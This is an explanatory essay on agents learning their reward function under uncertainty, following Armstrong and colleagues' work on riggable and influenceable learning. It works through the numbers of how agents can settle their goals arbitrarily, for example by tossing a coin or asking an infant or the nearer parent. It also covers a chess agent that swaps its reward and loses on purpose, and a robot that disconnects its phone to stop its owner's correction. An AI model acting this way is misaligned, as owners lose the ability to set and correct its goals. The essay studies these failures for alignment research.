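# When learning agents are incentivised to settle their own value uncertainty early

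## What does it mean for an agent to be unsure of its own goals?

Most designers of artificial agents write down what an agent should achieve before they switch it on. Getting that description right is hard, so researchers in reward learning leave part of it for later. The agent starts work with several candidate goals and learns which one applies from instructions, answers, corrections or the behaviour of the people around it. It can usually do better work once it has a single goal, so it may have a reason to settle on one quickly, and some quick ways of doing so don't depend on what people want.

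A household robot could specialise in cooking or in washing, but its owner has switched it on and left without saying which job it is for, and will not answer messages for some days. The robot can stand still, do a little of both jobs, or pick one and hope it is right. It can also toss a coin and treat the result as its instruction. A human servant would know that the coin has no bearing on what the owner meant, but whether the robot can use the coin this way depends entirely on how its designers set up its learning. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used this example in his post *Reward function learning* (2018) to work out which procedures should count as learning.

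Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, call it unrealistic to avoid the problem by learning first and acting afterwards, because nobody would be happy with a household robot that refused to bake a cake until it knew how to paint the walls. An agent in this position has to earn what reward it can now and learn more about its goal, while avoiding actions that would stop it from pursuing whichever goal turns out to be right. Robots in current research already face a mild form of this. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, built a method for cases where the human's input leaves out something that matters. The robot asks about the features still in doubt, and in simulation this beat the standard approach by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. Asking better questions helps little, though,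 if nobody replies for days.

### Rewards, policies and learning processes

At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation. Its history is the list of all its actions and observations so far. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A reward function scores what happens, and the agent tries to make that score high. When we say an agent "wants" something, we mean that the actions that lead to it have a higher expected score than the alternatives.

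In textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward function gives a number at every step, and these numbers are added up using a discount factor γ, which is above zero and at most one. Each payoff is multiplied by γ for every period of delay, so payoffs r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … today. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 that arrives one period from now counts as 9. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses a more general form, in which a reward function is any map from a complete history to a single number, including the discounted sum.

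An agent has value uncertainty when it does not know which of several reward functions it should maximise. Ordinary uncertainty is about the world, such as whether there is flour in the cupboard. The robot may know exactly how many pizzas it can bake and how many stains it can remove, but not which of the two counts as success. The LessWrong article *value learning* traces the design to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions, which play the same role as reward functions here, and a probability for each that depends on the agent's interactions so far.

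The agent's learning process is the rule that turns what it has done and seen into those probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues write it as P(R | h, ρ), the probability that the learning process ρ gives to reward function R after the complete history h. This definition is broader than the usual meaning of learning, because the probabilities don't have to track anything outside the agent. In *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), a companion post to the paper, Armstrong includes the case of an AI that writes its preferred goal on the ground and then takes whatever is on the ground as the truth, which also meets the formal definition.

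The agent's objective combines these pieces. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

To calculate a policy's value, we score every complete history it might produce under each reward function, weight those scores by the probabilities that the learning process gives the reward functions after that history, and then average over histories. A policy can raise this value by producing good outcomes or by changing which reward function is used to score them.

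### Finding out a goal and making one

Suppose the robot is told to maximise whatever reward function someone wrote on a sheet of paper an hour ago and sealed in an envelope. The robot does not know what is on the paper. It can try to find out by opening the envelope, asking the writer or looking for other clues, but it cannot change what was written. Now suppose the robot is told instead to maximise whatever reward function will be on the paper in an hour's time. It can then write on the paper itself. Armstrong came up with this pair of instructions and repeats it with colleagues in the 2020 paper. In both cases the robot may start at fifty-fifty and end up certain, but only in the second can it influence which reward function it becomes certain of.

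Opening the old envelope gives the robot evidence about a goal that already exists, while writing on the blank sheet makes the goal what it is. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the event could mislead the robot. A clue about the old message can point to the wrong task, because the message is already written. But if the robot writes "wash" on the sheet that defines its goal, it can't be wrong in thinking that its goal is washing. Armstrong raised an early version of this worry in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which describes an agent that updates its values as "selecting the values that it will come to possess", whereas ordinary machine learning picks up facts about the world.

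*Reward function learning* describes two versions of the robot's kitchen in which uncertainty about the goal leads to different behaviour. In the first, levers set the reward function and the robot can reach them. Its best plan is to cook the pizzas and then push the lever to "cook", which has no effect on the pizzas and only makes the reward function favour the cooking it has already done. In the second, the owner is in the far room and already wants either cooking or washing, with equal probability. The robot's best plan is then to go and ask the owner before doing the job.

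An agent's updating rule alone may not reveal whether the agent can only observe a fact or can also change it. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a coin lying on a rock. You can visit it in an hour, and you want to know which side will be up an hour after that. A sensible rule is to give each side a probability of one half before the visit, and afterwards to believe whatever you last saw. Exactly the same rule fits a visitor who is free to turn the coin over.

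Whether an agent is learning its goal or choosing it also depends on the state of the world. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent it asks recommends. If the parents agree on a career but the child doesn't know which, it discovers a fact by asking either of them. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. They call a learning process riggable if the agent can change the expected result, unriggable if the expected result is the same whatever the agent does, and uninfluenceable if the process only discovers facts that the agent cannot change.

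Researchers disagree about how far human wishes are a hidden fact that an agent could discover. Many current methods assume that they are. *MAVRL* (2026), for instance, infers one hidden reward function from several kinds of feedback at once. Armstrong questioned the assumption in *Learning values, or defining them?* (2017), which separates questions of fact from questions of definition. Whether a teapot is drifting between the orbits of Earth and Mars is a question of fact, however hard it is to check. Who properly won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England, in which Maradona scored with his hand, is a question of definition, because everyone already has the relevant facts. Armstrong argues that many procedures for "finding out" human values actually choose a definition of them.

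Some psychological evidence supports this. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent mortality rate. They conclude that asking people for their preferences also helps to form those preferences. Preferences can also change later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a human whose reward function changes over time, partly because of what the AI does. They show that a method which treats preferences as static may reward the AI for influencing people in ways they would not want.

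Commenters on another of Armstrong's posts, *Uninfluenceable learning agents* (2017), disagreed about whether a person's values exist before anybody asks about them. One held that they do, because they are implicit in the algorithm that the brain runs. Another granted that many everyday wishes probably exist in advance, but thought that views about how the universe should go in the long run form only through reflection. That division seems about right. Cook-or-wash is one of the easy cases, because an owner who bought the robot to get dinner made had that wish before the robot arrived. In harder cases, a human's answer may partly reveal existing values and partly create new ones. A coin toss is a much cleaner case to study because it provides no evidence about existing values.

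### Settling and deferring

An agent settles when its learning process assigns probability one to a single reward function. The goal it settles on may still be wrong. Settling is arbitrary when the event that causes it carries no information about what the humans want. The standard example is the coin toss. In another version of Armstrong's kitchen example, the robot can ask an infant, who answers at random, instead of the adult.

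An agent defers when it leaves the question open until the human answers. While it waits, it can do useful things to prepare for the answer. In a network operations example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model proposes a new route for traffic but is unsure whether the operator would approve, and the right behaviour may be to explain the trade-off and ask for confirmation.

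An agent can act on a guess about its goal without settling what the goal is. A robot that cooks on a guess still gives washing a probability of one half. If the goal turns out to be washing, the cooking scores nothing. A robot that has settled on cooking gives washing no probability, so by its own objective the cooking scores in full. If the learning process never reopens the question, the owner's eventual reply makes no difference.

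A coin toss can have this effect only if the learning process updates on it. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* compares two learning processes for a robot that can either wait for a human or randomise. In one, only the human's answer changes the probabilities, so a toss leaves the robot as uncertain as before. In the other, either event changes them, so a toss resolves the uncertainty as the human's answer would, but sooner. Armstrong describes agents that randomise their preferences in this way, as a sort of artificial learning, when the real learning process is slow or incomplete.

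### What a hurried agent might want

A robot that keeps ringing its owner might have any of three motives, and they call for different remedies.

A robot that is unsure what its owner wants may prefer to find out sooner. It would value a faster telephone line to the owner, and would rather have the owner's answer on Monday than on Friday. Flipping a coin would not help, because the result gives the robot no information about what the owner wants.

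Alternatively, the agent may want to settle its uncertainty by any means. It will then be as willing to flip the coin as to make the phone call, and will prefer the coin if it is quicker. It does not care which side comes up, as long as it ends up assigning probability one to a single reward function.

A robot that wants a particular answer would prefer a coin loaded in its favour, or a chance to persuade the owner to give that answer. The child choosing a career has this motive, because Armstrong and colleagues assign a value of 10 to being a banker and only 1 to being a doctor.

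The coin on the rock helps distinguish the last two motives. Armstrong points out that looking at the coin changes the spread of the agent's final probabilities, since the agent ends up certain instead of undecided, but leaves their average at one half. Turning the coin to heads moves the average. A fair toss that the learning process counts has the same effect on the spread and average as looking, so a test that checks only whether the agent is pushing its goal in some direction will not detect it.

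### The example in numbers

Which motives the cook-or-wash robot has depends on its payoffs. Cooking and washing are equally likely to be the right goal, and in each period the robot does one of three things:

| Action in the period | Payoff if the goal is cooking | Payoff if the goal is washing |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 10 | 0 |
| Wash | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 |

The compromise might be to cook the meals that cannot wait and wash the clothes that somebody needs tomorrow. It scores more than half of 10 because the most urgent part of each job is worth the most. Such compromises are common. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant that must book a flight without knowing how its owner weighs money against time. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take nine, five, two and one hours respectively, and the middle two look tolerable whether the owner cares more about money or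 time.

The discount factor is 0.9. The owner answers after five periods, so the robot works through periods 0 to 4 without the answer and has it from the start of period 5. The work has no end date, and tossing a coin takes no time. The owner has a fixed wish from the beginning, and the answer conveys it correctly. Those are generous assumptions, although the assistance game, the usual model of a helper that serves a human without knowing the human's reward function, also assumes that the human knows the goal.

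The figures are hypothetical. The example deliberately gives the right task a value of 10 whichever it is, so the robot gains nothing by steering the answer towards cooking. Any hurry it shows must come from an incentive to learn the answer sooner or to learn it by any means.

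## Why is it worth something to an agent to know its goal sooner?

The cook-or-wash robot earns 6 per period while it compromises and would earn 10 if it knew its task, because it could then choose a better action. The same reasoning applies to any agent that chooses by expected payoff, whatever the numbers.

### How the best payoff depends on belief

Let p be the robot's probability that the goal is cooking. One period of cooking has an expected payoff of 10p, one period of washing has 10(1 − p), and the compromise has 6 whatever p is. Plotted against p, each of these is a straight line. The robot takes whichever is highest, so the most it can expect in a period is

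V(p) = max{10p, 10(1 − p), 6}.

V falls from 10 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.4, stays there until p = 0.6, and rises back to 10 at p = 1. A function with this shape is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph.

Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, gives a short proof that covers any list of actions. Take two beliefs q and r, and a third belief λq + (1 − λ)r that lies between them. Let a be the best action at the middle belief. Because the expected payoff of a is linear in the belief, its payoff in the middle is λ times its payoff at q plus (1 − λ) times its payoff at r. At q the agent may have something better to do than a, and the same goes for r. So

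V(λq + (1 − λ)r) ≤ λV(q) + (1 − λ)V(r).

Suppose the agent will receive news that moves its belief to q with probability λ and to r otherwise. Its possible later beliefs must average out to its present one, because if it expected the news to move its belief in a particular direction, it would already have reason to move it. The left side of the inequality is the agent's expected payoff if it acts without the news, and the right side is its expected payoff if it acts with it. Spreading the belief towards 0 and 1 can never lower the average best payoff.

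The owner's answer moves the robot's belief from one half to either 0 or 1 and raises V from 6 to 10, so the value of information, meaning the rise in expected payoff from learning something before acting, is 4 per period. Less reliable information is worth less. If a neighbour guesses what the owner wants and is right 80% of the time, the robot's belief moves to 0.8 or 0.2, its best payoff is 8, and the guess is worth 2 per period. A guess that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because the compromise is still the best action whether the belief moves to 0.55 or 0.45.

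An agent gains nothing from information if the same action is best whatever it learns. Knowing the goal is therefore worth nothing if the same policy is best for both goals. If cooking and washing both begin with an hour of clearing the kitchen floor, the robot loses nothing by starting that hour without knowing which goal it has.

The argument also works for whole policies. A policy with a payoff of X if the goal is cooking and Y if it is washing has an expected payoff of pX + (1 − p)Y, which is again a straight line in p. This assumes that the policy can't change the goal, which is true here because the owner's wish is fixed.

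### What five periods of waiting cost

If the robot knows its goal from the start, it earns 10 in every period, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 today. If it has to wait, it compromises in periods 0 to 4 and earns 6 in each, which is worth 6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561), or about 24.6, today. From period 5 it earns 10 per period, which is worth 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 59.0, today. The total is about 83.6, which is about 16.4 less than if it had known from the start.

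More generally, suppose an agent can earn M per period when it knows its goal and m when it doesn't. Waiting n periods for the answer then costs

(M − m)(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

| Periods before the answer | Value today | Cost of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 96.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 83.6 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 73.9 | 26.1 |
| The answer never comes | 60 | 40 |

The robot would have reason to hurry even if it didn't discount the future. With a discount factor of 1, it would lose 4 in each of the five periods, or 20 in all, which is more than the original 16.4. Discounting shrinks the total loss, because some of it falls in later periods, but increases the loss as a share of everything the robot will ever earn. With γ = 0.99, the robot loses 19.6 out of 1,000 by waiting, or about 2%, compared with 16% in the original example.

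The quality of the compromise matters much more. If the compromise earned 9 per period, the robot would lose only 4.1 over the same wait. If there were no compromise and the robot had to guess, it would expect to earn 5 per period and lose 20.5 over the wait.

### Good's theorem on free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this result in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that the note was prompted by a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined someone about to bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding, and another given a longer list of facts. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the probability based on more evidence if both are correct relative to their evidence.

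Good's answer was that a bettor who can look at more evidence for free, and then choose, expects to do at least as well as one who chooses straight away. Write u(a, H) for the payoff of act a if hypothesis H is true, and P(H, e) for the probability that H is true and the observation has result e. Then

Σₑ maxₐ Σ_H P(H, e) u(a, H) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σ_H P(H, e) u(a, H).

On the left the agent picks the best act for each result separately, and on the right it picks one act for all results. Separate choices can't do worse on average, because the agent can still choose the same act for every result. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and can set a different tax regime in each US state instead of one for the whole country. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the observation shows.

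Others found this before Good. Torsell recounts that Frank Ramsey proved something similar in an unpublished note, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage included a proof in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

The theorem has several premises, which Ahmed and Salow set out:

- The observation is free, which rules out costs in time and missed opportunities as well as money.
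- Making the observation does not affect any event on which the success of the acts depends.
- The agent maximises expected utility.
- The agent updates by conditionalisation, so its new probabilities are its old ones conditional on what it has learned.
- The possible results don't overlap, and the agent learns exactly which one occurred.

An agent may do better not to look if one of these conditions fails. Even when they all hold, the agent gains only on average, and the neighbour's tip can still send the robot to the wrong job.

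Good's theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by getting the information, and this premise needs the most care in the robot's case. If the robot can keep compromising until the owner replies, it loses nothing by asking, and even a late answer raises its total from 60 to 83.6. But if it had to stand idle by the telephone for five periods to get the answer, it would earn nothing until period 5, and its total would be 59.0. That is slightly less than the 60 it gets from compromising for ever, so it would do better never to ask.

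### Which sources of information are better?

Good compared having some information with having none. The statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is better than another for everybody, whatever their payoffs and initial beliefs. In this literature, an experiment is any source of information, described by the probability of each result in each state of the world. The owner's reply and the neighbour's guess are both experiments.

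In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) adopted a definition of "more informative" from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Each way of using an experiment leads to an expected loss in each state. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every set of available actions, it lets the decision maker achieve every combination of these losses that the other allows. This is hard to check directly because there are infinitely many sets of actions.

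An easier test is whether someone could produce the worse experiment by scrambling the results of the better one, using chance but no further knowledge of the state. The 80% neighbour passes this test against the owner, because we could imitate the neighbour by taking the owner's true answer and reversing it one time in five. Börgers proves that this test is equivalent to the original definition, and that both are equivalent to the condition that the better experiment spreads the agent's later beliefs further apart around the same average. All three are also equivalent to the condition that the better experiment gives at least as high an expected payoff in every decision problem.

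In 1951 Blackwell proved that the scrambling test matches the definition, but his proof covered only cases with two possible states, like the robot's. Sherman and Stein extended the proof to any experiment with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

A coin toss ranks lowest in this ordering, because we can imitate it by ignoring the result of any other experiment and tossing a coin instead. Its value of information is therefore zero. Börgers adds the technical condition that the decision maker can already randomise between actions. Otherwise, pure noise could look useful because it widens the decision maker's options.

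Many pairs of experiments have no ranking, because which one is better depends on the agent's stakes. Suppose an owner who wants cooking leaves out a shopping list half the time and never leaves out detergent, while an owner who wants washing leaves out detergent half the time and never leaves a list. Take a robot that can either cook or do nothing, and that gets 10 for cooking when it should and −100 for cooking when it shouldn't. It will cook only if it is nearly certain that the owner wants cooking. Finding the list would make it certain, but looking for the detergent can't make it sure enough. Looking for the list is therefore worth 2.5 to this robot, and looking for the detergent is worth nothing. For a robot that faces the same stakes over washing, the values are reversed. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) proposes a criterion that ranks strictly more pairs, for a decision maker who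 doesn't know the initial probabilities and judges each action by its worst case among the probabilities that fit the data.

Under Good's premises, a robot that gets its owner's answer at once never does worse than one that gets it in period 5. The early robot has the answer during periods 0 to 4, when the late one is still waiting, and from period 5 on they know the same things. The early robot can therefore copy any plan that the late one follows.

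### When early answers seem to matter in themselves

The robot assigns a value of 100 to knowing that its goal is cooking, and the same value to knowing that its goal is washing. It values an even chance of one or the other at only 83.6 if it learns the result after five periods. The 16.4 difference comes from the work it does while it waits. In standard expected utility theory, a gamble between two equally good prizes is exactly as good as either prize, so an observer who saw only the robot's gambles, and not its work, might wrongly conclude that it violates the theory or dislikes suspense.

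Economists encountered this problem when they studied gambles over income. Mossin (1969), in *A Note on Uncertainty and Preferences in a Temporal Context*, and Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, considered people who must decide how much to spend before they know a gamble's outcome. Kreps and Porteus (1979) developed the theory in *Temporal von Neumann–Morgenstern and Induced Preferences*. A person has ordinary expected utility over consumption, which induces a preference over income gambles. If the model leaves out the spending decisions, the person appears to value early resolution for its own sake.

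The mathematics is the same as in Good's theorem. If a person learns prize z before choosing a, a gamble with probabilities P(z) is worth the average of the best payoffs, Σ_z P(z) maxₐ u(a, z). If they have to choose first, it is worth only maxₐ Σ_z P(z) u(a, z). This second expression is a maximum of linear functions of the probabilities, so it is convex in them, whereas a standard expected utility is linear. *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988) derives a formula for the effect when the gambles are fairly small. The formula fits many of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's observations of how people choose between gambles. Some apparent oddities in people's attitudes to risk could therefore come from decisions they make while they wait.

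Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with a woman who may get a large pay rise in several years. If she finds out now, she can save less or borrow more, so the news is useful before the money arrives. If she has no savings and can't borrow but still prefers to know now, economists call her preference intrinsic, since no choice seems to depend on the news. Experimenters also have to rule out the planning advantage. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) did this by offering subjects gambles over a tedious task and time watching YouTube instead of money, because people can't change what they will consume once they know it for certain.

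Even then the person may be making some choice that the economist can't see. The woman might buy furniture that suits a richer or a poorer future, or just prepare herself mentally. Ergin and Sarver show that this explanation is always available for a broad class of preferences. Any preference for early resolution that satisfies their axioms can be represented as if the person took a hidden action after the early news and before the late news. The value of a menu A of later options is

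V(A) = max over θ of { E[max over p in A of U(p, ω; θ)] − c(θ) }.

Here θ is the hidden action, c(θ) is its cost, and ω stands for tastes the person will discover only later. Someone who learns early which menu they will get can choose θ to suit it, whereas someone who learns late has to choose one θ for all the menus they might get.

Kreps and Porteus had already given an interpretation of this kind, and Mark Machina had extended it slightly in 1984. Ergin and Sarver also cover people who like to keep their options open, and people who care more about early news when they still have a choice to make. In their example, two pupils rank two schools, and the place that one pupil gets may depend on how the other ranks them. The matching rule makes an honest ranking the best one whatever the other pupil does, but news about the other's ranking can still be useful. The pupil's family may be choosing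 a house near one of the schools, or she may find it hard to compare them. Holding the whole match earlier would help the family choose a house, but it would not help a pupil avoid needless comparisons, because she needs to hear the other pupil's ranking before she works out her own.

Pennesi (2015), in *Costly information acquisition and the temporal resolution of uncertainty*, suggests a way to tell some of these cases apart. An American tourist will go to Greece or Italy, depending on the exchange rate, and would like to know the rate before spending time on weather forecasts for both countries. If there were only one thing to do in each country, the forecasts wouldn't help the tourist choose, and the tourist wouldn't care when the exchange rate became known. So if the preference for early news disappears when we remove every choice, the news was useful only for planning. If the preference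 remains, it may be intrinsic, although a hidden action of another kind could also explain it.

We can apply this test to the robot by shutting it in a cupboard for periods 0 to 4, where nothing it does affects its reward. Its total is 59.0 whether the owner's answer comes at the start or as the door opens in period 5, so it would give up no reward to hear sooner. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution of Uncertainty*, explain why this holds for standard expected utility in general. The expected value depends on how likely each sequence of consumption is, not on when the person finds out. The same is true of an expected sum of discounted rewards, so an agent that maximises such a sum has a reason to learn its goal sooner only because of the choices it makes before the answer comes. Under other objectives, the timing can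 matter in itself.

Those choices need not be visible from outside. Suppose the robot can plan while it is in the cupboard, and that planning for both jobs lowers its payoff by 2 while planning for one lowers it by 1. It would then give up as much as 1 unit of payoff to have the answer before it starts planning, even though an observer would see it do nothing.

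## When would an agent toss a coin instead of asking?

A coin toss gives the cook-or-wash robot no information about what its owner wants, but the robot may toss the coin anyway if its learning process updates on the result. The designer has to specify which events change the probabilities over reward functions, and can easily write "the goal is whatever position the switch is in" or "the goal is the first answer the robot gets" when they mean "the goal is what the owner wants". Under either rule, the robot can settle its goal right away by tossing a coin, so it has much less reason to wait for its owner.

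### Unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

Armstrong and colleagues define both properties relative to a prior ξ, which holds the agent's initial probabilities for the environments it might be in. An environment μ fixes how the world responds to anything the agent does, including what each person would say if the agent asked. A learning process ρ is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on the environment. There must be some rule η that gives each reward function a probability in each environment, such that after every complete history h

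P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

The last factor is ordinary Bayesian updating about the world, so the agent can learn more about μ but can't change it.

Unriggability is a weaker condition, and it concerns averages. Write e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R for the mixture of reward functions after history h, with each one weighted by its probability. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history hₘ, the expected mixture

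Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) e(h)

comes out the same for every policy π. A robot at even odds may know that it will end up certain, but no plan can move the average away from one half. This rules out the behaviour that *Why we want unbiased learning processes* warns about, in which an agent with a riggable process knowingly picks an action that scores worse on every goal it might have.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent's later beliefs about the environment average out to its present ones whatever it does. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose a robot's process settles on the first answer it gets, either from its owner or from a coin with "cook" on one side and "wash" on the other. The owner's wish and the way the coin lands give four equally likely environments. The robot settles on cooking half the time whether it tosses the coin or waits for the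 owner, so the process is unriggable.

In the environment where the owner wants washing and the coin would land on "cook", a robot that tosses the coin becomes certain that its goal is cooking, while a robot that waits becomes certain that its goal is washing. η would therefore have to make cooking the goal in this environment and also make washing the goal. No rule can do both, so the process is influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give this proof for the child who can ask either parent about a career, when all four combinations of parental answers are equally likely.

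### The same spread of goals, sooner

A robot that tosses a coin in period 0 and one that waits until period 5 both have an even chance of ending up with either goal. The first robot settles on a goal five periods earlier and can use those periods to specialise.

The argument holds for any set of goals. Let p(R) be the probability that the human will name reward function R, and suppose the coin has the same odds. By the agent's own objective, tossing now is worth

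Σ_R p(R) max_π R(π),

where R(π) is the expected score of policy π under R. Waiting is worth a similar sum, except that the plans for the different goals must all begin in the same way, because the agent can't tell them apart until the human answers. Dropping that restriction can never lower the maximum. The agent therefore likes the coin at least as much as the human, and it strictly prefers the coin unless one opening is best for every goal.

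Good's theorem on free information has the same form, but Good assumed that getting the information does not change the facts success depends on. Here the toss determines which goal the agent has, so the agent gains by its own objective, but others may not benefit.

A plan's nominal value is its score under the goal that the robot ends up with, and its true value is its score under what the owner wanted all along. A robot that lets a coin toss settle its goal earns a nominal 10 in every period, or 100 in total. The toss picks the right job only half the time, so the plan's true value is 50 if the robot never revisits the choice. Waiting and compromising is worth 83.6 on both measures, so tossing the coin instead raises the nominal value by 16.4 and lowers the true value by 33.6. The toss is also worse for the owner than compromising forever, which is worth 60.

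The robot would even stand idle for one period to fetch the coin, because the plan would still be worth a nominal 90. If fetching it took two idle periods, the plan would be worth 81, and the robot would prefer to compromise and wait.

If the coin does not count, the robot can still use it to guess. It would earn 5 per period on average until the owner answered and 10 per period afterwards, for a total of 79.5. That is less than the 83.6 from compromising, so this robot does not toss the coin.

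The matching odds keep the process unriggable, but they make little difference to the robot's reward. Cooking and washing both earn a reward of 10, so a coin with "cook" on both sides would also be worth a nominal 100.

### From a reward switch to an infant

Armstrong set out the idea in 2017 in *Rigged reward learning*, and credited this version to someone named only as Jessica. A domestic robot has a switch that selects tidying or cooking, and it expects a human to arrive in an hour and set the switch, with equal odds on each. If the robot sets the switch at random now, it can "get in a full extra hour of tidying/cooking". Armstrong contrasts this with rigging, where the robot sets the switch to cooking because cooking yields more reward.

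The post includes a graph of the convex curve from the previous section, with a straight line above it for an agent that learns the answer at once. Armstrong points out that the gap between the curve and the line measures both the incentive to learn and the incentive to randomise. For the cook-or-wash robot at even odds, the gap is 4 per period. Adjusting the payoffs changes both incentives together, so making the compromise better shrinks both. To remove the incentive to randomise and keep the incentive to ask, a designer has to change the learning process.

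Tossing a coin is an obvious cheat, and a designer might explicitly forbid it. Armstrong's version with an infant is harder to rule out, because the robot does ask a person. The robot starts between the kitchen and the washing. An infant, who answers at random, is one square to the west, and an adult is two squares to the east. The learning process settles on the first answer, whoever gives it, and the robot considers either answer equally likely from each person.

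*Reward function learning: the value function*, where Armstrong introduced this kitchen, assigns a reward of 1 for cooking the pizzas and 0.5 for washing up the mud, and subtracts 0.05 for each turn of activity. Asking the infant and then doing the job takes three turns and has a nominal value of 0.6. Asking the adult instead takes five turns and has a value of 0.5. The infant plan scores 0.1 higher because it takes two fewer turns. If the adult's wish is the one that matters, the robot does the wrong job half the time, so the infant plan has a true value of only 0.225.

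### The experiment with two parents

Armstrong and colleagues built the career example as a small grid and trained agents in it. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. A pile of money to the north gives 10 under the banker reward function, and a stethoscope to the south gives 1 under the doctor reward function. Each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The agent asks a parent by walking into that parent's square, and the first answer settles its goal. If it asks nobody, its goal remains an even mixture of the two reward functions.

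The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. Each of the 36 states combined one of twelve locations with one of three beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided). Agents took a random action 10% of the time and had at most ten steps per episode. The researchers repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

They compared a standard agent, which accepts either parent's answer, with an agent whose goal depends only on what the mother would say. They stipulated that the mother's answer is correct. In the relevant case, each parent is equally likely to name either career, and their answers are independent.

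| Plan | Nominal value for the standard agent | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the father, then follow the answer | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Ask the mother, then follow the answer | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Take the money without asking | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The standard agent learned to ask the father. The trip takes three turns, so the agent gets 9.7 if the father says banker and 0.7 if he says doctor, an average of 5.2. The other agent went to the mother, a round trip that takes two turns longer, and averaged 5.0. When the parents disagree, the standard agent pursues the wrong career and gets −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45.

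The last row of the table follows from the same payoffs. By the mother's standard, the agent would have done twice as well by going straight to the money without asking anyone. Asking the father did harm because his answer led the agent away from the guess with the higher payoff half the time and gave it no information about what the mother wanted.

In a second case, the parents always agree, but the agent doesn't know what they agree on. Both agents learned to ask the father, and both got a true reward of 5.2. This is sensible, since the father is nearest and either parent would give the same answer. An observer who only saw the agent walk to the father could not tell this harmless case from the harmful one.

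The experiment confirms a calculation that one can do by hand, in a world of twelve squares where the researchers wrote the learning process themselves. It shows that a standard training method finds the shortcut when the shortcut scores higher, even by only 0.2, though the agents took a long time to learn it. It does not estimate how often designers would write such a process by accident. The figure of 2.45 also depends on the stipulation that the mother is the authority. If the father were the authority, the same behaviour would be worth 5.2.

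### Losing at chess on purpose

An influenceable process can do damage even when the agent learns nothing sooner. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and its reward function normally gives a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can take an action that swaps the reward functions without swapping the sides. If it does, it will play white when its goal is for black to win, and vice versa.

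The process is unriggable, because the agent has an even chance of wanting white to win whether or not it makes the swap. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then deliberately loses. If it would normally win half its games against an equal opponent, trying to lose can raise its nominal score from about one half to nearly 1, while its score as a chess player falls to nearly zero.

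The coin-tossing robot makes its goal independent of the owner's wish, and the chess agent reverses the link between its goal and the side it plays. In both cases, each goal still comes up half the time on average. Unriggability constrains how often each goal comes up, but the agent can still choose the circumstances in which it does.

### What happens when the owner answers later

A robot that tosses a coin in period 0 will still hear from its owner in period 5, so there must be a rule for what the late answer changes. The nominal value of 100 assumed a first-answer rule, under which the late answer changes nothing. The examples with the infant and the parents both use this kind of rule. It gives the robot the clearest reason to hurry, because the first answer, whether from the coin or the owner, is permanent.

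Under a last-answer rule, the owner's reply replaces the coin's result. Armstrong and colleagues' value formula scores the complete history by the final goal, so if the robot spends five periods cooking because of a coin and the owner then says "wash", the cooking scores nothing. Following the coin is therefore worth 79.5, and the robot does better to compromise, as it would if the coin did not count.

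The coin becomes useful again if the owner's answer never arrives. A robot that can disconnect its telephone and then toss gets a nominal 100, so it would give up as much as 16.4 to disconnect. The last-answer rule therefore gives the robot a reason to stop the owner from answering, even though it looks safer than the first-answer rule because the owner has the final word. This calculation assumes that the robot must disconnect before it sees the coin land, and that it can't toss again after hearing from the owner. Otherwise it could keep whichever result suited the work it had already done, and the process would be riggable.

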